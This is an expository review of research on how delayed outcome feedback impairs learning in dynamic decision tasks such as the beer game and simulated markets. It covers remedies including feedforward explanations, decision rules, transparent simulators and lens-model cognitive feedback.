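# Interventions that improve learning when outcome feedback is delayed

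## Why late outcomes teach badly and how remedies are tested

People learn much of their work by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. This depends on seeing the result soon and knowing which action produced it. In many jobs neither condition holds. A manager who orders too much stock or a planner who builds too much capacity sees the effect weeks or years later, mixed with the effects of everything done in between. Researchers in psychology and management have studied this problem since the 1960s, often with simulations that compress months or years into an hour or two. They have also tested remedies, including explanations before the task, other kinds of feedback, slower practice, reviews of finished runs and decision aids. People who have to approve the work of AI agents before its consequences are known now face the same problem.

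Researchers call this kind of situation a *dynamic decision task*, meaning a series of linked decisions in which the situation changes both by itself and in response to what the person does. Laboratory versions vary widely in size. *Exploration of Outcome Feedback* mentions a simulated sugar factory with a few variables and a single decision, and a simulated welfare system with more than a hundred variables and six simultaneous decisions. Many of these tasks centre on a *stock*, a quantity that builds up or drains over time, such as an inventory or the amount of fluid in a patient's body, a medical example from Gonzalez and Brunstein's *Training for Emergencies* (2009). People can change a stock only by changing what flows in or out. The *delay* is the time between an action and its effect on the stock, or between a change in the stock and the moment when the person learns of it.

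### A shop with a four-week delay

Suppose a shop wants to keep 100 units in stock. It sells and orders 10 units a week, and every order arrives four weeks later. In week 1, sales rise to 15 a week and stay there. Each week the delivery comes in, customers buy, and then the manager places an order.

One manager orders enough each week to replace that week's sales plus any shortfall from the target stock of 100, ignoring goods already on order. Another manager takes those goods into account. For the next four weeks, the shop will receive 10 units a week and sell 15, so its stock will fall by 20 whatever anyone orders now. This manager orders 35 units once (15 to match sales and 20 to make up the shortfall), then 15 a week.

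| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on order | Order | Stock, counting goods on order | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 20 | 95 | 35 |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 90 | 15 |
| 3 | 85 | 30 | 85 | 15 |
| 4 | 80 | 35 | 80 | 15 |
| 5 | 85 | 30 | 100 | 15 |
| 6 | 95 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| 7 | 110 | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| 8 | 130 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| 9 | 145 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| 10 | 150 | 0 | 100 | 15 |

The manager who counts goods on order has stock back at 100 in week 5, while the one who ignores them sees it fall to 80 in week 4 and reach 150 in week 10.

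The manager can learn nothing from the stock figures alone through week 4, because both ways of ordering give the same stock. The week 5 figure is misleading. The shop has 85 units when it could have had 100, which suggests that the manager should have ordered more, but too many units are already on their way. In weeks 8 to 10 the manager orders nothing, yet the stock climbs because the units ordered in weeks 4 to 6 are arriving.

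The error is also in the ordering rule rather than in any single order. Each order made sense given the empty shelf space that week, but the rule has the manager keep reordering the same missing units until they arrive. From week 1 to week 6, the manager ordered 70 units more than the shop sold, to fill a gap that was never larger than 20. If the manager keeps following the rule, stock drops to 55 in week 17 and then climbs to 220 in week 23, while sales stay at 15 throughout. A manager who saw those swings could easily attribute them to changes in customer demand.

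The manager could get several kinds of information. *Outcome feedback* gives the result of a decision without explaining it, such as the fact that the stock is 150. *Feedforward* is explanation, rules or advice given before a person acts, such as advice to subtract goods on order. A cue is anything observable that might guide the decision, here sales, the stock on the shelf and the goods on order. *Cognitive feedback* describes how cues relate to outcomes, how the person uses the cues, and how well the two match. It might show the manager that stock depends on orders from four weeks ago, while the manager's own orders depend only on sales and the stock on the shelf. The part that describes the task, here the four-week link, is called *task information*. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) compared outcome feedback, feedforward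 and cognitive feedback in one experiment.

A delay hurts learning when it makes an action hard to link to its effect. Lateness alone does not explain the difficulty, since memory researchers have found that people who answer a quiz question sometimes remember the correct answer better if they see it after a delay than if they see it at once. In a quiz, though, the late correction comes with its question, and nothing the learner did in the meantime has changed the right answer. The stock in week 10 depends on six orders and ten weeks of sales, so the effect of any one order is hard to pick out.

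### The beer game and the misperception of feedback

Sterman (1987; journal version 1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, tested whether people really order like the manager who ignores goods on order. The test used the Beer Distribution Game, a board game from MIT that management teachers had by then used for nearly three decades. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain and waits several weeks for it, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 onwards, and nothing else changes.

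Teams did very badly, with costs averaging ten times a benchmark that Sterman computed by simulating a simple ordering rule with the best settings and the same limits on information. Stocks ran out, and backlogs peaked at 35 cases on average between weeks 20 and 25. A few weeks later, the average player had a surplus of 40. Orders also grew on their way up the chain. Customers had raised their demand by four cases a week, and factories' orders peaked at 32. These figures come from 11 of 48 games (44 people), because Sterman dropped games with large bookkeeping errors. Games with the highest costs were slightly more prone to such errors, so the figures probably make the players look a little better than they were.

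To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each person's orders:

order = expected sales + α × (T − stock − β × goods on order), and never less than zero.

Here α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of goods on order that the player counts. T is the target for the stock plus the counted goods on order. Both shop managers have α = 1. The one who ignores goods on order has β = 0 and T = 100. The other has β = 1 and T = 145, because at 15 sales a week, 45 units should be on the way when the manager orders. In week 1 that gives 15 + (145 − 95 − 30) = 35. In Sterman's simulations of the beer game, α = 1 and β = 1 were also the best values. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a β above two-thirds. Sterman compares the rule with β = 0 to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes,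 until the first one arrives.

The players' explanations matter more for learning. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and most blamed this imagined wave for their results. When asked how they could do better, many wanted better demand forecasts. Sterman concluded that outcome feedback alone may not be enough for learning, because people who look for an outside cause will put their effort into the wrong thing. Later evidence supports the point about forecasts. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players the distribution of customer demand, and the growing swings up the chain (the "bullwhip effect") persisted.

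The players could see little of the chain and depended on three other people, but people also did badly in a companion experiment that removed most of these handicaps. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), Sterman had 49 people, including students, economists and company presidents, each manage the part of an economy that makes machines and other capital goods. They played alone, without a time limit, and with every variable on the screen. Outside demand rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and then stayed constant. The score was the average gap between the production that demand called for and the capacity available, so lower was better, and the best possible score was 19. The mean was 591, 31 times the best possible score. Without one disastrous run it was 432, and the best player scored 78. Only four people brought the system back to balance before the end. In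 27 of the 49 runs, the estimated weight that players gave to goods on order was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Sterman called the errors behind these results *misperceptions of feedback*. "Feedback" here means the loop through which a decision changes the conditions for later decisions, a different sense than in "outcome feedback". People misperceived delays, correcting gaps too aggressively and forgetting what they had already set in motion. They also missed their own effect on the environment. In the investment game, machine makers need machines themselves, so an order meant to relieve a shortage first adds to demand and makes the shortage worse. When the shortage ends, demand drops just as the last orders come in. Sterman simulated the players' average rule without this loop from orders to demand, and the system settled quickly and without swings, so the rule would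 have worked in the simpler world the players apparently thought they were in.

"Misperception" may not fully describe the problem, though. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), recorded people's reasons for their decisions and found that they were aware of the factors that made the task complex but could not cope with them. Some of the difficulty also arises without any delay or feedback loop. Gonzalez and Brunstein gave medical students a graph of the fluid entering and leaving a patient over 30 hours. More than 95% could identify when most fluid went in and when most came out, but only 27% could say when the amount in the body was highest, and 18% when it was lowest. Delivering results sooner would not by itself help someone who cannot work out how flows add up to a stock.

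### Delay, feedback strength and practice

If Sterman's explanation is right, performance should get worse as delays lengthen and feedback loops grow stronger. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied the length of the delay and how strongly production affected sales in a simulated factory, and told people before each run which conditions applied. Performance, measured as the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, averaged 0.70 when production had no effect on sales and about 0.48 when the effect was strongest. The length of the delay made no difference, but only nine people completed the study, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

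*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) again varied delay and feedback strength. Hsiao and Richardson report its results in *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies from 1978 to 1997. Performance fell as self-reinforcing feedback grew stronger. People did not spend correspondingly more time on their decisions when the feedback was stronger or the delay was longer. Someone who noticed that the problem had become harder and was searching for a good rule would probably slow down, so these people either did not notice or did not know how to use the extra time.

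The review reports that, across the literature, delays harm performance in very different tasks, with a single exception. Diehl's null result therefore looks like a product of the small sample or of that particular task. The evidence on feedback strength is less uniform than Sterman's account suggests. *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* describes another stock game, in which scores fell as delays grew but did not fall with stronger feedback. They rose somewhat, which the paper attributes to a technical side effect of its performance measure.

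None of this shows whether people can learn, because Sterman's participants played the beer game only once, and a single run shows only how people start out. Sterman thought learning was possible and gave the example of inexperienced drinkers, who drink too much because alcohol acts with a delay. Most of them learn, because the whole cycle takes an evening and the result is obvious the next morning. In business and economic settings, Sterman argued, learning may take longer than a person stays in the job.

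In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006), Fu and Gonzalez replied to the pessimistic view that people lack the mental ability to handle such systems. They had 20 people play a 52-week beer game 20 times each. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth. Half of the players thought aloud during these three games. On average, their mentions of goods on order rose from 2.1 to 6.6, and their plans or predictions about the future from 0.5 to 7, while mentions of their own inventory or backlog fell from 16.9 to 5.3. So with enough practice, people did begin to use the information that Sterman's players had neglected.

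In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez gave 20 other people a screen without the figures that players don't need, such as the other firms' inventories. Costs in the first game averaged 218, compared with 372 on the full screen. Players with the simpler screen reached good play several games sooner, but the other group caught up by about the tenth game. In the eleventh, costs were 157 with the simpler screen and 153 with the full one.

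This is good evidence against the view that people cannot learn such tasks at all, but weaker evidence that experience will solve the problem outside the laboratory. Over ten games of 52 weeks, players placed the equivalent of ten years of weekly orders. The game was also easier than Sterman's, because a computer played the other three firms and passed demand along without amplifying it. Customer demand followed the same pattern in every game, with its changes shifted by at most two weeks, so players could have learned the pattern in addition to how the system worked.

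Other studies of repeated play had similar results. Nearly all the studies of practice in Hsiao and Richardson found that it improved performance. But in Paich and Sterman's *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), people repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market, and experience did not reduce the harm done by complex feedback.

It is also unclear what practice improves. In several of the reviewed experiments, people got better at controlling a system over time but no better, and sometimes worse, at answering questions about it. Another researcher, Sanderson, suspected that they had practised too little, and found that performance and knowledge did rise together over a longer period. A person's *mental model*, their beliefs about what causes what in a system, can evidently lag behind their skill. A better score therefore does not prove that the person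 understands the system, and it may depend on circumstances that will not last.

### Four tests of a gain

The timing and the task therefore matter when researchers measure a remedy's effect. Suppose the shop manager gets a display that adds up the goods on order and suggests how much to buy.

Performance with the help in place is the easiest thing to measure. If the stock stays near 100, the display works as a tool, which is enough for some purposes. But this isn't evidence of learning, because a manager who copies the suggested number gets the same stock as one who understands it. In Fu and Gonzalez's second experiment, players did well with the shorter screen in the early games. They were never switched back to the full screen, so we don't know how they would have done on it.

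In a test after removal, people do the same task without the display they practised with. The comparison group must have practised for just as long without the display, because practice alone can cut costs by three-quarters, as it did in the beer game. A manager who relied on the display may do worse on this test than one who never had it.

The manager may also do well on the afternoon of the training and badly a month later, and only a later test can detect this. This matters a great deal for decisions that people make rarely. Both this test and the one given right after the help is removed measure *retention*, which is performance on the same task without the help.

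*Transfer* is performance on a changed or new task after training. Deliveries might now take eight weeks, or the manager might move from ordering goods to hiring staff who need months of training. Counting what is already on the way could still work in these cases, whereas a memorised "order 35, then 15" will fail. Experimenters can test transfer by changing only the conditions of a task. In a study that Gonzalez and Brunstein describe, people trained for two days at different speeds, and everyone worked at the fast speed on the third. Delay itself seems to make transfer harder. *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* found that every group improved at its own version of the stock game with repeated trials, but it also found evidence that delay kept people from applying what they had learned to other versions.

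## Explaining the system before people practise

The shop manager could have avoided the swings by understanding from the start that everything already on order would still arrive. The most direct remedy for late outcomes is to tell people such things before they begin, which is called feedforward. It can contain three kinds of information. A causal explanation describes how the system works, including its stocks and delays. A decision rule specifies how to turn the available figures into a decision. Tactical advice covers situations to watch for or mistakes to avoid, but people must judge for themselves when it applies.

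| | What the shop manager hears | What it should change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | "Orders take four weeks. After a rise in sales, stock will keep falling until the larger orders arrive." | Beliefs about what causes the swings | The manager doesn't understand it, or can't turn it into an order |
| Decision rule | "Order this week's sales plus 145, minus the stock and the goods on order." | Which figures the manager uses and how much weight each gets | The manager miscalculates, gives up on it, or keeps using it after conditions change |
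| Tactical advice | "Don't overreact when stock runs low." | What the manager notices and treats as a warning | It is too general to act on, or wrong for this situation |

The rule's figure of 145 is right only while sales are 15 a week and deliveries take four weeks. If deliveries took eight weeks, the right figure would be 205, and a manager who kept using 145 would end up with a stock of 40 instead of 100. A manager who knew how the 145 was calculated could work out the new figure.

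Researchers define "feedforward" differently. Gary and Wood, in *Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid* (2007), use it only for decision rules and classify a causal diagram as cognitive feedback. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid gave feedforward as a training session before the task, and some authors also use the word for replays of an expert's decisions. A diagram that people study beforehand and can consult while they play can count as both feedforward and cognitive feedback.

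### People who know about a delay and don't allow for it

Sterman's example of the inexperienced drinker suggests a simple test of whether explanation helps, because the missing fact is easy to state. Alcohol passes through the stomach before it reaches the blood, so a drink takes effect late. In *Overshooting alcohol intoxication, an experimental study of one cause and two cures*, high school students used simulators with a short or a long stomach delay. With the long delay, simulated blood alcohol rose far above the intended level. Telling students about the delay did not significantly reduce the overshoot.

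A non-significant result doesn't prove that the information was useless, but information alone might not be enough. Someone who knows that a drink takes time to work still has to keep track of the alcohol in the stomach that hasn't yet reached the blood, just as the manager has to keep track of goods on order. The students' behaviour fitted a simple feedback strategy, which suggests that they were reacting to the current blood alcohol level instead.

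In the beer game, most of Sterman's players wrongly blamed swings in orders on fluctuating customer demand. Croson, Donohue and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014) by fixing demand at four cases a week, telling every player this, and starting each supply chain in balance. Players could keep costs at the minimum by passing on every order unchanged. Orders still swung, the swings grew up the chain, and the vast majority of players gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. Dogan and Sterman analysed data from a game with the same announcement and concluded that players typically did not understand its time delays or its stocks and flows.

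Another possibility is that players ordered extra because they didn't trust their partners. Many said afterwards that they couldn't predict what their teammates would do. To test this, Croson and colleagues had a computer play the other three positions by the best possible rule. The swings shrank, so distrust probably played a part. But most human players still gave too little weight to goods already on order, even though their partners were now completely reliable.

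### Simulators that show their structure

Players of a business simulator usually see the results of their decisions but not the model that produces them. Designers can make the simulator *transparent* by showing the model's structure, often as a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows link each variable to the ones it affects. In *Model Transparency in Educational System Dynamics*, Alessi treats transparency as a matter of degree and argues that hiding the model may suit some learning goals better.

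Größler, Maier and Milling (2000), in *Enhancing Learning Capabilities by Providing Transparency in Business Simulators*, report an experiment on explaining a system before people practise, and conclude mainly that more research is needed. Größler's earlier conference paper, *Structural Transparency as an Element of Business Simulators* (1998), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty-four graduate students ran a simulated company in three 45-minute scenarios. Twelve of them first had a 45-minute session of lecture and exercises on the company's feedback loops, and could open help pages about its structure while they played. Ten had only the help pages, and the other 12 had neither. The two groups that didn't get the session on feedback loops got a lecture on business ratios instead, which Größler expected to be useless.

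Only the group with the session on feedback loops clearly improved on a knowledge test, and it beat the control group in the third scenario, in which the company was close to bankruptcy. The help pages had little effect, probably because people seldom opened them (about once every four rounds, though this varied widely between individuals). Größler therefore merged the help-only group with the control group. Compared with this merged group, the students who attended the session gained more knowledge (p = 0.023) and played better (p = 0.031).

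That is encouraging for explanations that someone actually teaches. However, Größler chose the merged comparison after seeing the results. The students had also picked their own groups, although they didn't know how the groups differed. No group attended the session without also having the help pages, which Größler later called a mistake.

A much larger experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Effects of structural transparency in system dynamics simulators on performance and understanding* (2015), Kopainsky and Alessi had 247 students govern a fictional developing country for 50 simulated years. Every five years, the students decided how much to spend on education, health and roads to maximise income per person after interest on the country's debt. Before the main run, two groups could move a slider for each kind of spending and immediately see how the country would develop. One group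 saw only graphs, while the other saw the graphs inside a causal-loop diagram, with explanations of the variables and arrows. A control group did a reading task instead.

Median income at the end was 359 in the control group, 921 in the group that explored with graphs alone and 842 in the group that also saw the diagram. Both exploring groups did significantly better than the control group, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.93). Trying out decisions in advance therefore helped, but seeing the system's structure did not measurably improve performance further.

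The diagram did improve students' explanations somewhat. When they wrote advice to the prime minister just before the main run, those who had seen the diagram described more elements of a good strategy than those who had seen only graphs. On a multiple-choice test, the groups differed only on the question about which kind of spending would raise income soonest. The diagram group did better on it than the control group, but not significantly better than the graphs-only group. Kopainsky and Alessi point out that the students didn't have to do anything with the diagram, and suggest that a more active form of explanation might work better.

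Gary and Wood had 99 students launch a new product in a version of the simulated market that Paich and Sterman had used. About half first did exercises with a causal-loop diagram and could then consult it for three runs, each covering ten simulated years. Everyone then played three more runs without it. The diagram improved scores on a knowledge test given before these last runs, especially in a simpler version of the market. Students with better knowledge scores also earned more afterwards, but Gary and Wood found no significant effect of the diagram itself on profits in the last three runs.

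This null result is weaker evidence against the diagram than it appears. The analysis controlled for knowledge, so it in effect compared people who knew equally much, and any profit the diagram produced by improving their knowledge would not show up. Gary and Wood acknowledge that such an indirect benefit may exist. People also rated the diagram moderately hard to use (4.78 on a nine-point difficulty scale), and Gary and Wood recommend starting with far simpler ones.

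### Rules that people receive and don't follow

A decision rule should avoid part of this problem, because people no longer have to work out for themselves what an explanation implies. Bois, in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, tested a rule and a new explanation in the same experiment. The task was STRATEGEM-2, the investment game in which Sterman's players had done so badly, and in which lower scores are better. Half of the participants read Sterman's original instructions. The other half worked through a new on-screen tutorial, which concentrated on the idea of equilibrium and included questions with immediate answers. Half of each group also received a card with a rule that two other researchers, Richardson and Rohrbaugh, had developed:

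order = 2 × depreciation + shortfall ÷ 2 − own orders not yet filled.

Depreciation is the capacity that wears out each round, always 10% of the total. The shortfall is the total backlog of orders minus current capacity. Someone who follows the rule exactly scores 67.

The last term matters most. Suppose capacity is 500 and the backlog has just risen to 550, of which 50 are the player's own orders. The rule gives an order of 100 + 25 − 50 = 75. A player who replaces the 50 worn-out units and adds half the shortfall also orders 75. By the next round, this order has joined the backlog and the shortfall has grown to about 130. The rule now gives about 84, but the other player orders about 114 because they are also responding to their own unfilled orders, which make up part of the shortfall.

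Bois recruited 150 students and analysed 138, after removing 12 who had scored worse than 4,000 in at least one of the two scored runs. Both the tutorial and the card improved the average score over the two runs, but the effects were only just statistically significant. Within single runs, only the card had a significant effect, and only in the second run. Removing people for very bad scores could also have biased these results, since the tutorial or the card may have affected who scored that badly.

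The card achieved much less than it could have. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, scores across all four groups were around 550, although half of the players held a rule that would have scored 67. Bois saw some people throw the card away and others start the calculation and later abandon it. The card also mistakenly told people to treat a negative shortfall as zero, when Bois had meant a negative order. Anyone who followed it literally would have kept ordering too much when capacity was already too high.

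Bois blames low motivation for part of the weak effect. About half of the players strongly agreed that they had done their best. The tutorial and the card both helped these players significantly, but neither significantly helped the rest. However, Bois asked the question after the game, when people had already seen their scores, so doing well may have led them to say that they had tried hard.

Croson and colleagues found a similar problem in the beer game. In one experiment, they told all four players the best ordering rule, which explicitly included considering goods on order. The swings in orders became significantly smaller, but a large majority of players still gave goods on order too little weight. Some of the improvement may have come from greater trust, because every player knew the others had heard the same rule.

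Delay may be one reason people abandon good rules. A shop manager who tries the better rule for four weeks does extra arithmetic each time and sees no benefit. People who don't know why a rule works have little reason to persist with it until the results arrive.

### An officer's advice and a list of common errors

*Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario* (Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger, 2006) tested tactical advice in a commercial video game. Students with no experience of the game or military tactics commanded 135 units defending an airfield. To win, they had to destroy the attackers without losing more than a quarter of their own force. Each student fought the battle ten times and predicted the result each time. After predicting, one group read ten items of advice from an army lieutenant colonel with 22 years of experience. One item was to send soldiers with missiles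 against attack helicopters immediately. Another was that enemy scouts near the airfield meant an attack from front and rear was coming.

The advice did not reliably improve the predictions, the share of battles won or the match between the two. By the second half of the experiment, though, the group with advice was winning faster than the group without. This evidence is weak because the analysis covered only nine people per group. The statistics for the speed of victory imply that only 13 people entered that comparison, presumably because the others had not won in both halves. With so few people, the experiment could also easily have missed a useful effect on wins.

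In the group given advice, players' predictions depended on how many enemy helicopters they had destroyed in the previous battle, which gives some idea of what the advice changed. Destroying helicopters did matter for winning, but players also had to avoid losing too many missile soldiers while doing so, and neither group's predictions reflected that combination. So people seem to have learned what to look at before learning how the parts of the battle interacted. Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that most of the advice was too general, that novices lacked the background to apply it and that written advice was not enough. They planned to try more concrete instructions, more experienced players and demonstrations.

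Hermida and Güss, in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training* (2024), tested even more general advice on two different tasks. An experimenter spent ten minutes going through a list of 16 common errors with the participants, such as ignoring how a situation will develop, or no longer monitoring something because it is going well. The control group saw the list only after the task.

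In one task, 76 students ran a chocolate company for a simulated year. Trained students finished with an average of about $1.27 million and the others with about $0.96 million, but results varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the other task, 99 students spent ten minutes directing fire engines and helicopters against forest fires. The median share of land saved was 97.4% with the training and 84.1% without it (p < 0.001). The trained group also changed its commands more often in the first minute, and people who did so tended to save more land.

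The firefighting result is the clearest performance gain from advice in these studies. Its cause is less clear, because the control group did nothing during the ten minutes that the others spent with the experimenter. The extra attention, or a hint that the task would be tricky, might have helped even without the advice. The firefighting game also gives fast feedback. The chocolate company has over a thousand variables and changes only when the player moves on to the next month, so it is closer to the problem of late and mixed outcomes, but the evidence there was weaker.

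Hermida and Güss acknowledge the limits of such a list. It includes warnings against both planning too little and planning too much, and people still have to work out which one applies. Advice about eating before drinking also depends on the situation. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Moxnes and Jensen concluded from research on the stomach delay, published in 2009, that eating before going out is sensible for people who intend to have a fixed number of drinks. It may be bad advice for people who drink until they feel drunk enough, because a full stomach greatly lengthens the delay and makes it easier to overshoot.

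### When understanding and performance come apart

In several of these experiments, people understood more but performed no better. Hermida and Güss describe a 2015 study with 110 participants, in which Kretzschmar and Süß trained students for up to seven hours on five different simulations and then tested them on a sixth. The trained students were significantly better at finding out how the new system worked, but no better at controlling it.

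In Größler's experiment, knowledge scores and game scores had a correlation of 0.149, so differences in knowledge accounted for about 2% of the differences in play. The correlation was low partly because the game scores were unreliable, since people who did well in one scenario often did badly in another. The standard correction for this, and for the smaller unreliability of the knowledge test, raises the correlation only to about 0.25. The test also measured more than memorisation, since most of it required students to predict what would happen to the company after a particular decision.

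Größler, in *Musings about the effectiveness and evaluation of business simulators*, explains how this can happen. Knowledge affects results only by changing behaviour, and it may do so late or not at all. Behaviour can also improve without knowledge that people can put into words, so researchers who measure only knowledge would miss the improvement. Größler therefore argues for measuring both knowledge and performance.

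The size of the gap varies, since Gary and Wood found that people with more accurate mental models earned higher profits. In a later paper, they reported that people can decide well if they understand a few key relationships, even without an accurate picture of the whole system. This may explain some of the disappointing results with diagrams. A complete diagram gives every arrow the same prominence, but the shop manager mainly needs the one linking today's orders to the stock in four weeks.

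*How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies from 2010 to 2024 in which people learned by building or using models of this kind. Most treated learning as a change in understanding. Only eight measured how well people decided, and all eight were laboratory experiments, so the review found no field evidence that working with a model improves real decisions. Most of the studies tested people within minutes or hours, so it is unclear whether an explanation would still help a manager whose next large decision is months away.

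## Feedback on how cues and judgments relate to outcomes

Cognitive feedback describes the pattern across a number of a person's decisions instead of the result of one, so it can address that person's own mistakes, which an explanation given before the task can't. It can also help when results are delayed. A company that has records of old decisions, with results that are now known, can work out which cues predicted those results and tell people who won't see the results of their own decisions for years.

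Most research on cognitive feedback uses the *lens model*. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to study perception, building on an idea from his colleague Fritz Heider. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied it to the judgments of clinical psychologists, and researchers have since used it to study those of weather forecasters, doctors, teachers and investors.

### The lens model and its equation

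Suppose an admissions officer predicts applicants' college grades from their school grades, a test score and an interview. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) compares such cues to a lens through which people view something they can't observe directly. Each cue may be strongly or weakly related to college grades, and the officer gives each one some weight. The better these weights match the actual relationships, the more accurate the predictions can be.

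To measure this, researchers ask a person to judge many cases with known outcomes. They then fit two linear formulas, which are weighted sums of the cues. One predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the person's judgments. The *lens model equation* uses these formulas to break accuracy down into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Here r is accuracy, the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes. It is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The other symbols are also correlations:

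- Re is *predictability*, the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the outcome formula. It is low if college grades depend mostly on things that the cues don't capture.
- Rs is *consistency*, the correlation between the person's judgments and the formula fitted to them. An officer who gives identical files different predictions on different days has a low Rs.
- G is *matching*, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the officer weights the cues in the right proportions.
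- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer notices something useful that the formulas miss, such as a remark in a reference letter.

In Hammond's study, ten psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median accuracy was 0.47. Unlike this figure alone, the equation can show whether the psychologists used the wrong features, used the right ones inconsistently, or did about as well as anyone could with inkblots.

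If Re is 0.8 and C is 0 for the admissions officer, the second term is zero and accuracy equals G × Re × Rs.

| | Matching (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| After matching improves | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| After consistency improves | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| After both improve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Better matching helps more in this example because matching was so poor. Since the equation multiplies the three numbers, the lowest one usually leaves the most room for improvement. An officer with G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.4 would start with a similar accuracy, 0.29, but would gain far more from becoming consistent than from better matching. The second term can matter too. If C were 0.3, the officer in the first row would have an accuracy of 0.41 instead of 0.28.

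Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers; the 2008 journal version, under the same title, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. On average, accuracy was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Matching was clearly worse in tasks with more than three cues, at 0.71 compared with 0.88 in simpler ones, while consistency didn't depend on the number of cues. So in tasks as complicated as most real ones, people's main difficulty is knowing which cues to weight and how much.

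Inconsistency still lowers accuracy. The product of G and Re estimates how accurate people would be if they applied their own rule the same way every time, and it averaged 0.64. So a formula that copied a typical person's rule, including its mistaken weights, should be more accurate than the person.

### What each part of cognitive feedback can repair

Task information is meant to improve matching, the fit between how much weight a person gives each cue and how well that cue predicts the outcome. For example, an admissions officer might learn that test scores predict college grades well and that interviews hardly predict them at all. Task information could also make judgments more consistent, because someone with a clear rule has less reason to improvise.

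Information about a person's own use of cues might show an officer that their predictions depend mostly on the interview, or that they have made different predictions for similar files. This could help the officer be more consistent, but it can help them weight the cues correctly only if they already have some idea what the weights should be.

Feedback can also describe how well a person's judgments match outcomes, using figures such as r, the correlation between judgments and outcomes, and G, which measures how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the cues' actual relation to outcomes. An officer who learns that G is 0.5 knows that their weights are wrong, but not which ones to change. Making outcomes more predictable requires better cues, which none of this feedback provides.

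The shop manager who ignores goods on order has only a matching problem. The β in Sterman's ordering rule is in effect a cue weight, and this manager's is 0 when it should be 1. Advice to be more consistent would not help, because the manager already follows the same bad rule every week.

People can sometimes work out the right weights from outcomes alone when the outcomes come immediately. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) describes an experiment in which 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the correct answer after each one. Within 20 trials, they were giving the most weight to the best cue and the least to the useless one. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the roles of those two cues, and the nurses took more than 40 trials to get the order right again. Someone who makes one such decision a month would need over three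 years for that many trials, even if every result arrived immediately.

Karelaia and Hogarth summarise earlier research in which outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where it may even do harm. This may be because people who adjust their weights after every miss are partly reacting to noise, which makes them less consistent. In the equation, a predictability of 0.8 means that even the best linear rule leaves 36% of the variation in outcomes unexplained (1 − 0.8²).

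### Which part does the work

In two 1965 experiments in Holzworth's bibliography, people made better judgments when they received information about how the cues related to the outcome. Newton had people predict school grades from four cues. Five groups were told how accurate they had been, along with varying amounts of other information. The three groups that also learned how strongly each cue was related to grades became significantly more accurate. Todd and Hammond had 72 students estimate a number on the back of a card from three features of a drawing on the front. Students did better when they could compare how they used the features with how the features actually related to the number than when they were shown the correct number after each card. Getting both kinds of feedback was no better than getting the comparison alone.

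Such experiments often provided several kinds of information together, so it was unclear which one people needed. In 1989, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research and divided cognitive feedback into the three parts described above. They concluded that task information appeared to cause the improvements.

Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this directly. They asked 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win, and to make the predictions again a week later. Before the second round, four of five randomly assigned groups received feedback. One got task information, another got information about their own judgments, a third got both, and the fourth got both plus information about how well the two matched.

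All three groups that received task information predicted wins significantly better than the group without feedback. Their predictions correlated more strongly with actual wins and came closer to them. Students who received information only about their own judgments did no better than those who received no feedback, and adding other kinds of feedback to task information brought no further benefit. All groups rated their feedback as about equally understandable and helpful, so an organisation that chooses feedback by asking people what they find useful could easily choose a kind that doesn't improve their predictions.

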